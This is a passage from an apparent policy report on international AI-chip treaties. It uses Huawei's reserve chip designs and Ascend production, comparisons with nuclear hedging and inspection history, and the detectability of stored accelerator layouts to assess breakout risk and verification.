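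Huawei was already using many of its reserve designs in products. Ren described a "1+1" policy under which Huawei took half its chips from American companies and half from its own unit, HiSilicon. But in 2018, HiSilicon supplied about $7.5 billion worth of chips and outside vendors about $21 billion, so Huawei's own designs made up only 26 percent by value. Price may explain part of the difference, since Ren said that Huawei's own chips cost much less. Designs already in products avoided much of the ageing that affects an archived layout, because customers could expose their faults and engineers could revise them.

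Outsiders doubted that HiSilicon could manage alone. In a Reuters story carried by SABC News, Linda Sui, an analyst at Strategy Analytics, said she would be surprised if it could do without any US suppliers. The investment bank Jefferies noted that HiSilicon designed its chips with software from American firms such as Synopsys. Ren said that Huawei could make all the high-end chips it needed, but also that it outsourced production. When a journalist asked whether Washington might put pressure on TSMC, he replied that this was not happening.

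### A year with the foundry open

TSMC continued to make HiSilicon's chips for the next 12 months, and the backup plan worked fairly well. HiSilicon's sales in the first quarter of 2020 rose 54 percent from a year earlier to $2.67 billion, and Huawei accounted for 90 percent of them, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Chip Dreams in Crosshairs of Latest U.S. Assault* (2020). The article attributes the increase to Huawei replacing American chips with its own.

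Some of that growth probably came from stockpiling, because Huawei expected tighter restrictions and placed extra orders with its manufacturers. Its inventory of chips and other components grew by 73 percent in 2019, to 167.4 billion yuan ($23.5 billion), while its revenue grew by 19 percent. The restrictions were also incomplete, because the US government repeatedly extended a temporary licence for certain dealings with Huawei. Huawei's experience that year is good evidence that finished designs can quickly replace foreign products when a leading fab will make them, but it does not show how the company would have coped with a complete cut-off.

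### The foundry closes

On 15 May 2020, the US Department of Commerce extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made with certain American equipment. The new rule applied to chips produced from the design specifications of Huawei or its listed affiliates, including HiSilicon, according to JD Supra. Huawei could still buy standard chips from companies such as Taiwan's MediaTek, but it now needed a US licence to have its own designs made at TSMC. Factories that had already started production had 120 days to deliver.

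This made a finished design, the Kirin 9000 phone processor, unusable within four months. TSMC was already making the chip on its 5-nanometre process, so the layout was proven in silicon and a set of masks existed, which put the design near the top of the ladder of readiness. Fortune (2020) reported that Richard Yu, Huawei's consumer chief, said in August that production would end on 15 September and that this might be the last generation of high-end Kirin chips.

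Moving production to SMIC, China's largest foundry, would not have solved the problem, because SMIC was still at 14 nanometres and also depended on American equipment. Stockpiled chips gave Huawei some time, but analysts expected the custom chips to last only until about the end of 2020. Sheng Linghai of the research firm Gartner thought stockpiling suited base stations better than phones, because customers replace base stations less often.

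The next high-end Kirin appeared in late August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found the Kirin 9000s, a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* describes a different floorplan from the Kirin 9000's and processor cores that Huawei had designed itself, so despite the similar name, the chip was not simply the old layout made at a new fab.

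The Mate 60 Pro went on sale about 39 months after the new rule. If a new design takes 18 months and masks, wafers and packaging take another six, as assumed earlier, engineers who started in May 2020 would have had chips more than a year before the phone's release. The fab was therefore probably the bottleneck, and a stored design would have saved little or no time. This is a rough estimate, because SMIC's process may have been ready well before Huawei chose to launch a phone.

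HiSilicon's engineers were probably more valuable than its stored design files. The unit had more than 7,000 employees in 2020, and they could adapt their knowledge to a manufacturing process that the Kirin 9000 had not used. They also had working design software for 7 nanometres, although the teardown could not show whose software it was.

Progress in phone chips then slowed. The Kirin 9010, which followed in 2024, used the same SMIC process, according to Sohail's *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced*. In 2026, Huawei introduced the Kirin 9050, which uses a technique called LogicFolding to place some of its circuits on two stacked layers. Yu presented the technique as a way around China's lack of EUV machines, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

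### Where the Ascend accelerators came from

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are closer to the chips a treaty would limit, but their output figures combine dies made in China with a large stock made abroad. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo.

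That stock was large enough to cover production in 2024 and 2025. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. Of the 805,000 accelerators estimated for 2025, 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, that year's production needed about 1.46 million dies. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, so they needed roughly 0.5–0.8 million more. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of the dies, the two years would have required at most about 2.8 million.

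SMIC also supplied dies, and it is unclear how much Huawei still needed TSMC's by 2025. Patel and colleagues write that output would have been much lower without the foreign dies. But they also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei could have used. If they are right, the foreign dies mattered most while SMIC was struggling to start production, and afterwards memory limited output more than the supply of dies did.

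China had also stockpiled foreign memory. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 7 million of the stacks in the month between the December 2024 announcement of US memory controls and the compliance deadline.

Chinese fabs expanded in the meantime, largely with foreign machines. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Japan and the Netherlands sometimes took six months to match new American controls, and Chinese companies used these delays to buy years' worth of equipment. Huawei was also building its own fabs and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

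For 2026, Epoch AI estimates output of 1.5 million Ascends. Its breakdown by memory source shows how much of the total still depended on foreign supplies:

| Accelerator | Memory | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
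| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips would use foreign HBM, and only 16 percent Chinese HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative. Its 2025 total of 800,000 is close to that of Patel and colleagues, but it draws on some of the same analysts' data, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Half of the 2026 total comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed to use slower memory because HBM was scarce. The chip is mainly for the stage of inference in which a model processes its prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. In 2025, Patel and colleagues had forecast that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. A stored 910C layout could not have used the slower memory, because its interface requires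 HBM.

The new chips also suit SMIC's factories better. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400, probably because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of good dies is

*Y* = e^(−*δA*),

where *δ* is the number of defects per unit area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre Kirin dies work. At the same defect density, about 18 percent of the 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the smaller ones. By the earlier formula for dies per wafer, one wafer would provide about 14 good large dies or 50 good small ones, enough for 7 accelerators or 25. The smaller dies contain less circuitry, but the wafer would still produce about twice as much working silicon. The real difference may be smaller,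 because manufacturers can switch off faulty sections.

Huawei's newer designs therefore added a good deal to its output, even though it was already making an accelerator. But they did so only because SMIC had built the capacity to manufacture the chips.

### What carries over to a state under a treaty

Huawei's experience does not give a breakout time, because Huawei never faced a treaty limit and so there is no date of breakout to measure from. Thirty-nine months is also a poor estimate of how long a withdrawing state would wait for a fab. China had no suitable production line when TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, and the United States was trying to keep it from getting one. A state that had built up a chip industry under a treaty might have a line ready on the day it left. It could also accept high costs and low yields that a phone company could not.

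In other respects, Huawei had advantages that a state with a secret reserve would mostly lack. No treaty inspectors monitored SMIC's fabs, so Huawei could have trial chips made, find their faults and revise the designs. It could also develop its accelerators in public. In September 2026, it brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT to early 2027 and set out plans as far as 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

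A state that kept its accelerator in storage would also lose the help of customers. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A chipmaker learns from failures like this what to fix in its software. The state would learn about such problems only after it broke out.

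The case is more informative about where China would start if a treaty came into force now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, but this matters more for commercial competition than for breakout. A 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so the 240,000 units with Chinese HBM would equal about 120,000 H100s. At that rate, five days' production would match the 1,600 H100s that could reach the draft treaty's training limit in a week. China would also have proven layouts for domestic fabs, so it would not need a secret new design for its first chips.

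Huawei's reserve also shows that preparation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary business. Ren said the company funded and staffed its main products and their backups together, and he could not say how much the backups had cost. The clearest public evidence of the backups' purpose came from Huawei, after the sanctions began. Later claims have been harder to confirm. In 2024, an alleged letter about a contingency plan for PC chips spread on a Huawei app forum, but staff said they had received no such document, according to TechNode's *Huawei's PC chipset contingency plan does not exist, Huawei staff say* (2024).

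## Comparison with nuclear hedging

Huawei's backup chips were also ordinary products, so outsiders could not easily tell what they were for. Governments have had the same trouble with civilian nuclear programmes since the 1950s, because plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Some states have deliberately kept the option of making bombs without using it, a policy known as hedging. Scholars disagree about whether hedging protects a state or provokes its rivals, and their arguments can help predict how a design reserve might affect a chip treaty.

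### Hedging, latency and Japan

Forecasts in the 1960s predicted dozens of nuclear-armed states, but Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count only ten that have ever obtained nuclear weapons. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* explains the difference partly by *nuclear hedging*, a position between pursuing the weapons and giving them up. A hedging state keeps, or at least appears to keep, a workable option to make nuclear weapons with its own technology within a few weeks to a few years. On this definition, a government with chip layouts that only a foreign fab could manufacture would not be hedging, because the capacity would not be its own.

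Nuclear latency refers only to the technical ability to build nuclear weapons. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, describes it as having many or all of the necessary technologies, materials and skills without full operational weaponization, whatever the purpose. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define it more narrowly, as a capability that builds up unintentionally through peaceful or other military programmes. On their rough timescale, a latent state is more than two years from a weapon, a hedging state is more than six months away, and a threshold state could have one within about three to six months of deciding to build it.

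A design reserve corresponds to hedging rather than latency, because someone has to keep it usable on purpose.

Japan shows that the ability to build nuclear weapons does not prove an intent to build them. It has been able to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel since the 1970s, and in 1988 the United States consented to its enrichment and reprocessing programme. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could make a crude nuclear device within a year, and other estimates range from less than six months to two years. But Japan has also ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear plants.

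Matthew Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, lists Japan among the countries that have embraced hedging. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that Japan has active plans for a weapons option. Japan's plutonium is consistent with both views, so the disagreement has to be about decisions and motives. Japan's government is now reviewing its three principles against possessing, making or hosting nuclear weapons, a review that met domestic opposition when it was announced in 2025. If Japan dropped the principles, outsiders would learn something about its intentions, though its technical capability would be the same.

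Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence analysts often attributed weapons intent to states that had little or no desire for the bomb, because the analysts did not seriously consider other motives. The same mistake would be even easier to make when judging why chip companies keep archives.

### How an unarmed programme could deter

A state deters a rival by convincing it that an unwelcome action will fail or cost too much. Fuhrmann describes three ways in which a state without nuclear weapons might do this:

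- **Deterrence by proliferation.** The state threatens to build a bomb if its rival takes the action. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said in 1961 that his country would obtain nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel built them.
- **Deterrence by delayed attack.** The state threatens to build a bomb during a conflict and then use it. China and North Korea might be cautious towards Japan for this reason, even if Japan never made the threat aloud.
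- **Deterrence by doubt.** The rival cannot rule out that the state already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have one. It had none, and the coalition attacked anyway.

Deterrence by proliferation is the easiest of these to apply to chips. A government could say that it would start making accelerators if another party exceeded its cap. Delayed attack is a weaker parallel because an accelerator is not a weapon. The state would have to make the chips, install them, train or run an AI system on them, and then find a military use for it. Deterrence by doubt would depend on other parties suspecting that the state already had hidden accelerators. A stored layout alone would not create that suspicion, and a treaty would try to remove it by registering chips as they left the factory.

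Delay weakens all these threats. The rival may not think several steps ahead, or it may expect to win before the punishment arrives. In Fuhrmann's example, a state is five years from a bomb and its attacker needs four years to win. Leaders also care less about distant consequences, particularly if they expect to be out of office by then. Carrying out the threat would harm the defender too, and merely making it might provoke a preventive attack.

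Fuhrmann thinks a state can overcome these problems if it has a known ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which shortens the delay, and if the stakes are high enough to justify building a bomb. For deterrence by proliferation, the state must also show restraint, because its rival has no reason to hold back unless it believes the state will stay unarmed if left alone.

A reserve of chip designs can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, so a government that wanted deterrence would have to reveal at least part of its reserve. Secrecy would suit a government that planned to break out, although a government might also hide its reserve to avoid embarrassment or to protect commercial secrets.

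Announcing that it has stored chip designs might not be enough for a state to convince its rivals that it could break out quickly. Fuhrmann argues that an active enrichment plant is a convincing signal because it costs money and invites foreign pressure. In the early 1980s, Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina, but Argentina had an active enrichment programme and worried other governments much more. A stored chip design costs almost nothing to keep, so rivals would probably take more notice of a fab that could manufacture it.

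Some analysts doubt that latency deters. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, thought it would encourage instability, as states rushed to arm before their rivals. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it unwise to rely on every government having the necessary foresight. Mehta and Whitlark, in an earlier study that Fuhrmann quotes, found that latency by itself brings few security benefits. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, calls the concept slippery but accepts that countries very close to having a weapon seem to gain some deterrence from it.

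Fuhrmann replies that much of this debate is about a different question, whether latency could replace real arsenals in a disarmed world. Even if latency would be a poor replacement there, it might still provide some protection in a world where other states have bombs. He also concedes that the debate has relied more on logic than on evidence.

Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and a broader campaign began in February 2026. Levite and Dalton write that Iran's leaders might reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb had left them vulnerable. This supports the sceptics, but the case also fits Fuhrmann's condition about restraint, because Israel apparently attacked only after concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold.

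### How close is the analogy?

The case for treating a design reserve as a kind of hedging rests on five similarities, and the table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Premise | Nuclear weapons | AI chips | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material | Capacity at a suitable fab, and HBM | Good, but a state cannot store fab capacity |
| Separable design knowledge | Weapon design | Layout and logic code | Good, but a layout is tied to one process |
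| Civilian cover | Reactor fuel and research | The commercial chip industry | Stronger for chips |
| Short final step | Weeks or months | Several months, then a ramp | Partial |
| Response from rivals | Sanctions, strikes, matching weapons | Probably sanctions, sabotage, matching production | Plausible but untested |

Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, seven succeeded, according to Fuhrmann. They took an average of ten years to build a demonstration plant and fifteen to build a large one. The IAEA assumes that a first weapon needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so inspectors have a definite quantity to look for.

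A suitable fab is also scarce and slow to build, but its nuclear counterpart is the enrichment plant. The counterpart of enriched uranium would be a stock of finished dies, or of the HBM that goes with them. The difference matters because a state can stockpile dies and HBM before it breaks out, but it cannot later recover the wafers that an idle fab could have produced.

By 2025, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for several weapons after further enrichment, and it had already done most of the enrichment work. A state that has a fab and a stored chip layout but has made no AI chips resembles a country that has a bomb design and an enrichment plant but has enriched no uranium for weapons. If the fab is already making phone processors, however, the state can switch it to AI chips by loading different masks.

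In both fields, design is separate from production and yields information that a state can copy and hide. But design is a fairly small part of making a crude bomb. Fuhrmann writes that a state with enough fissile material could make something like the Hiroshima bomb with relative ease. On the estimates used earlier, designing an accelerator takes at least as long as manufacturing it. If a fab is ready, a stored design can therefore save a larger share of the total time for chips than for a crude bomb.

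A bomb design is much more portable than a chip layout. It depends on the material available, but not on which plant enriched the uranium. A stolen bomb design could therefore be useful to any state with suitable material, whereas a stolen chip layout is useful only at a fab that runs the same process.

Testing differs as well. Weapon designers can carry out a *cold test*, which uses no fissile material and produces no nuclear yield. Chip engineers can similarly find some faults without using scarce fab capacity, by running their logic on an emulator. To find the rest, they have to make physical chips in a fab that inspectors may be watching.

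The closest similarity is probably that civilian work can disguise preparations for breakout, and this cover is stronger for chips. Levite and Dalton compare nuclear states to mountaineers who start on the same path as casual hikers, so nobody can tell early on who is heading for the summit. Later, a few activities look suspicious because they have little peaceful use, such as enriching uranium above 20 percent or casting it as metal. A newly finished layout for a forbidden accelerator might be a comparable warning sign. But accelerators, unlike bombs, have many civilian customers, so a company could plausibly say that it was preparing for the treaty to end or its limits to rise.

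The final step takes longer for chips than for nuclear weapons. Under the illustrative values used earlier, a state with a proven layout and a fab already running the process would have its first accelerators after seven months, just outside the range for a nuclear threshold state. If it had also stored the masks, it would need about five months, which is within that range. Only the more advanced kinds of reserve are therefore comparable to the nuclear threshold, and even they would yield only a few chips at first.

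Rivals have often responded forcefully to nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which states seriously considered preventive attacks on an adversary's nuclear plants. But governments also hesitate. Levite and Dalton point out that Israel held back for years after Iran passed the 20 percent limit that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had publicly called a red line in 2012.

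A rival attacking a chip programme would gain little by trying to destroy the designs. Iraq once hid centrifuge parts under a rose bush in a scientist's garden, and design files would be even easier to hide. Fabs, by contrast, are large, immobile and full of machines that are hard to replace. Attacking one would also not spread radioactive material, a danger that makes governments reluctant to bomb operating nuclear plants. If an attack increased the time needed to prepare a fab from 3 months to 48, the surviving layout would no longer save any time.

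### Ageing, copies and quantity

Fissile material lasts for decades, and the basic design of the Hiroshima bomb would still work today. Levite and Dalton note that facilities, knowledge and personnel deteriorate much faster, so a threshold state has to spend money to maintain them. A design reserve depends heavily on these, so it would gradually turn back into mere latency if neglected. To prevent this, a government would have to keep paying for engineers, software and fab time.

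The number of existing copies is a bigger difference. When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, five states had tested nuclear weapons, and their governments guarded the designs. At the start of a chip treaty, several private companies and the fabs and mask makers that serve them would already have finished accelerator layouts. Governments could not treat possession of a layout as an unusual step, the way they might treat a new enrichment plant.

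An AI breakout also differs in requiring many chips, which weakens the analogy. Analysts measure nuclear breakout by the time needed to obtain material for one weapon, because a single bomb can change how other states treat its owner. The 1,600 H100s that could reach the draft treaty's training limit in a week would need about two years for a run a hundred times larger. With 100,000 chips, that run would take about 12 days if the work divided perfectly.

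A state that had produced the chips would still need somewhere to run them. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts, roughly ten times the level at which satellites reliably detect data centres. The state could spread the chips over smaller sites, with some loss of efficiency, or take over existing data centres. But chip breakout would generally be gradual, and other governments could act after the first chips appeared and before there were enough to matter. This delay is good for the treaty, but it also makes a threat to start production a weaker deterrent than a threat to build a bomb, because the punishment would arrive slowly.

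### How inspectors have dealt with weapon designs

Nuclear inspectors have much more experience with nuclear material than with designs. The NPT forbids non-nuclear states to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but does not define those words. Levite and Dalton write that the negotiators understood that a state could get close to building a bomb while obeying the rules. The treaty lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice. North Korea is the only member to have broken out openly, according to a monograph from the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

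The IAEA checks whether states have declared their nuclear material correctly and completely. It has no routine mandate to investigate weapon design or delivery systems, though the UN Security Council can grant one in a particular case. Even with material, Baker finds that the older inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that governments greatly strengthened it after Iraq came close to a bomb. He knows of no major failure by the stronger system. Four cases show what happened when inspectors also had to deal with information.

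#### South Africa

South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, after the government had destroyed the design documents. That September, the IAEA reported to its General Conference that inspectors had checked production records against the country's stock of enriched uranium and visited the former weapons sites. They had also watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

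Inspectors could compare South Africa's uranium with the records of its production, but no measurement could prove that nobody had kept a copy of the designs. Former staff could explain what they had destroyed, and the inspectors found no sign that a weapons capability remained. South Africa's openness made its account much easier to believe, but a state preparing to break out would be unlikely to cooperate as fully.

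#### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran a smuggling network that supplied Libya, among others. Libya had drawings for a bomb when it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. IAEA inspectors sealed the drawings before they went to the United States in January 2004. The IAEA's September 2008 report on Libya revealed that the network had also held weapon-design information in electronic form, which made it easier to spread than paper drawings.

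Swiss investigators found such files among the records of the Tinner family, engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government had them destroyed under IAEA supervision, but officials later discovered more copies in the federal prosecutor's archive. Switzerland was cooperating and still lost track of copies in its own offices, so inspectors could hardly expect a complete count from a hostile government.

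#### Iran's archive

In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages of documents and many discs. The material described a weapons programme that Iran had halted in 2003. The IAEA had concluded in December 2015 that Iran carried out coordinated work before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. Iran had kept its records for about 15 years, partly under the most intrusive inspections it had ever accepted, before a foreign intelligence service found them.

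The archive still helped lead inspectors to former sites where they took samples and found traces of processed uranium. Iran could not dismiss this physical evidence as an Israeli forgery.

The archive also illustrates how hard it is to infer intent from stored plans. Israel presented it as proof that Iran wanted to resume the programme, and detailed bomb plans are hard to explain as ordinary record-keeping. But bureaucracies keep old papers for many reasons, and the archive alone does not show that anyone had decided to build a weapon.

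#### Section T of the 2015 Iran deal

The most direct precedent for a ban on design work is Section T of Annex I to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. Under Section T, Iran agreed not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. It accepted similar bans on certain detonation systems, on specialised cameras and X-ray equipment for studying explosions, and on explosively driven neutron sources. Iran could use the detonation systems, cameras and X-ray equipment for non-nuclear purposes if the deal's Joint Commission approved and the use was subject to monitoring.

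Section T covered software as well as equipment, but it did not specify how inspectors would check compliance. It required no general declaration of relevant computers or programs and gave the IAEA no specific right to examine them. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, told Reuters that its tools for verifying Section T were limited. Russia argued that Section T was outside the agency's authority, while the United States wanted inspectors to verify it, at military sites if necessary. Iran rejected such visits. The IAEA's later reports listed Section T among the commitments it was verifying but did not describe the work in detail.

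The argument lost much of its practical importance as the deal collapsed. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran sharply reduced inspectors' access in February 2021. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, and Iran declared the deal over the following month. Section T had no expiry date, but it now matters mainly as a drafting precedent. In 2026, Levite and Dalton were still proposing a standing body under the Security Council to investigate weapons work outside the IAEA's routine mandate, so the gap Section T was supposed to fill remains.

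### Would reserves steady a treaty or weaken it?

The argument that reserves could stabilize a treaty has also been made about nuclear weapons. In 1984, the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. He argued that nobody would gain from cheating because the victims could soon rearm. The NPT relied on a milder version of this idea. According to Levite and Dalton, some states would renounce nuclear weapons only if they could keep the option of building them in an emergency, and allowing this helped bring many of those states into the treaty. A government that feared being left behind might similarly be more willing to give up accelerators if it could keep the designs.

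Other writers have worried that a breakdown could lead to a race to rearm. The strategist Herman Kahn wrote of a "mobilization war", in which the side that rearmed fastest would gain a dominant position. Thomas Schelling had warned in 1962 that a state might attack first if it expected its opponent to rearm.

A simple calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose state A breaks out secretly and state B notices *L* months later and immediately starts its own programme. If *b*_A and *b*_B are their breakout times, A reaches the target ahead of B by

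lead = *L* + *b*_B − *b*_A.

Other governments have *b*_A − *L* months to stop A after its breakout becomes known. The table uses the earlier estimates for a fab that is ready in 3 months, which are 30 months without a reserve and 15 months with one. It also assumes that B notices after 3 months.

| Who has a reserve? | A's lead over B | Time left to stop A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 months | 27 months |
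| Only A | 18 months | 12 months |
| Only B | None; B finishes 12 months earlier | 27 months |
| Both | 3 months | 12 months |

A reserve improves each state's position by 15 months, whatever the other state does. If both have one, however, A's lead is the same as if neither did, and everyone else has 15 fewer months to respond. A reserve therefore protects the member that holds it but reduces the warning time that protects all members. It makes the most sense for a government that suspects its rival already has one but cannot check.

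The result depends on how long it takes to prepare a fab. If each state needed 48 months, breakout would take 60 months in all four cases. A's lead would be 3 months, and other governments would have 57 months to act. The insurance and the race would both matter little, and members would have less reason to worry about one another's archives.

The value of insurance also depends on why the treaty exists. If its members mainly fear falling behind militarily, being able to match A's chips protects B. Scher and colleagues instead fear that somebody will build a superintelligence that nobody can control. In that case, a second state rushing to train its own system would add to the danger. B's threat to follow A would also be less credible, because carrying it out would endanger B as well. The months available to stop A would matter much more than B's ability to keep up, and matching reserves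 in both states would be worse than none.

Whether states would build matching reserves is uncertain. Leaders have often threatened to match a rival's nuclear weapons. The Shah of Iran did so in 1974, and Saudi leaders have more recently said they would follow Iran if it acquired a bomb. These threats concern weapons, so they are weaker evidence that states match one another's hedging. Levite and Dalton list 21 countries that explored nuclear weapons without acquiring them, and few of these tried to reach or stay at the threshold. Some accepted American security guarantees instead, and others decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits or faced opposition at home.

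Those restraints would probably be weaker for chips. An enrichment programme is expensive, takes years and attracts foreign attention. A leading-edge mask set costs about $40 million, and a country with a chip industry already has designers, software and old layouts. It could maintain a modest reserve without a public debate, and its rivals could reasonably assume that it had one. Undeclared reserves seem more likely to weaken a treaty than to stabilize it, at least where members keep fabs that could start making accelerators within a few months.

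## Whether inspectors can detect stored designs and tools

If governments assume that every member with a chip industry keeps a reserve, inspections could help by showing which members do not. Whether they could do this depends on what inspectors are trying to establish. Inspectors have almost no chance of proving that a layout does not exist, and a moderate chance of noticing serious work to keep one usable. If they have access to the fabs, they have a good chance of catching a fab that is making the chips.

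### What existing proposals would check

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements cover fabs in much more detail than chip designs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, none of which is meant to find stored chip designs. One of the ten is fab inspection. Inspectors would work out how many chips a fab produces and of what kind, using the number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on output. They could also sample part-finished chips to check for any control mechanisms that the parties had agreed to build in.

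Scher and Thiergart come closer by suggesting that inspectors might evaluate chip designs and test a few randomly chosen chips. These checks would be meant to confirm that new chips contain the agreed control mechanisms and no hidden way around them. Inspectors would therefore study only designs that a manufacturer intended to produce, not layouts kept in storage.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, including the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. It suggests verifying these limits by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures might expose a team designing a new accelerator, but they are less suited to detecting one that maintains an old design. The draft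 also does not list stored designs among the things to monitor.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts 28 mechanisms by whether they target covert projects, declared high-risk organisations, declared chips or the wider spread of the technology. Its methods for finding covert projects might uncover a secret chip-design team, but the paper does not list stored designs as a separate target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on AI models, data, code and large-scale computing.

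### Does a layout exist?

Inspectors can infer that layouts exist for the best-known accelerators without searching for them. Nvidia sold the H100 in large numbers, so it must have had a layout for the chip, and other governments would assume that it kept one. It is harder to show that a state has no layouts beyond those of its known products.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends monitoring computing hardware partly because it is physical and countable, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. A chip layout is just as easy to copy, so inspectors who deleted one copy could not know whether it was the last. Switzerland lost track of bomb designs in its own offices even while cooperating with inspectors.

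Inspectors cannot be sure of finding even every large data centre, and data centres are much easier to find than stored designs. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can be fully confident that no facility has been deliberately hidden, even one as powerful as 100,000 H100s, though hiding one that large would be difficult. They estimate that about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to an owner. Further tracing might leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Inspectors have no production total from which to work out a similar limit on the number of hidden copies of a chip layout.

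Finding a stored chip design would be weak evidence that a company plans to break the treaty, because companies with no such plans also keep old designs. Inspectors could find more useful evidence in other files, such as a recent budget for maintaining the design.

### Signs of upkeep and manufacture

The work of keeping a reserve usable can leave traces. The table lists signs of upkeep first and signs of manufacture last.

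| Signal | What it could reveal | Lawful work that looks the same | Access inspectors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and tips from staff | Who maintains a design, and why | Support for products already sold | Private contact with engineers |
| Purchase and licence records | Which tools and circuit blocks a site can use | Design of any permitted chip | Vendors' sales and licence-key records |
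| Process data exchanged by designer and fab | Work to fit a layout to the current process | Updates to any other product | The fab's customer records |
| Large verification computers | Months of testing on a new or altered design | Testing of phone, network and graphics chips | Usage logs, and probably the design itself |
| Test chips | Trials of new circuits or a whole accelerator | Trials of a new manufacturing process | Wafer records and samples |
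| Mask orders | A layout on its way to production | Permitted chips, repairs and replacement masks | Order books and mask data |
| Packaging trials | Processor dies joined to HBM | Work on permitted accelerators | The packaging line and HBM accounts |

#### Staff

Engineers and managers are the best source of evidence about purpose, because they may know why their employer is paying for the work, but there are many of them. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, while the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. They say that states could monitor people who design and make chips if they accepted the extra cost. They suggest monitoring the manufacturing companies as a cheaper option, since a small group of people could not build its own fab. This reasoning works well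 for hidden production but less well for a reserve, because a small team can look after a layout without a fab.

Whistleblowers could reduce the number of people inspectors need to interview. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers and their relatives from retaliation, offer them asylum and cancel any non-disclosure agreement that prevented them from reporting. The protection covers information about actual, attempted or planned violations, and about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. If the treaty allowed companies to keep old chip layouts, an engineer who reported one might not be protected.

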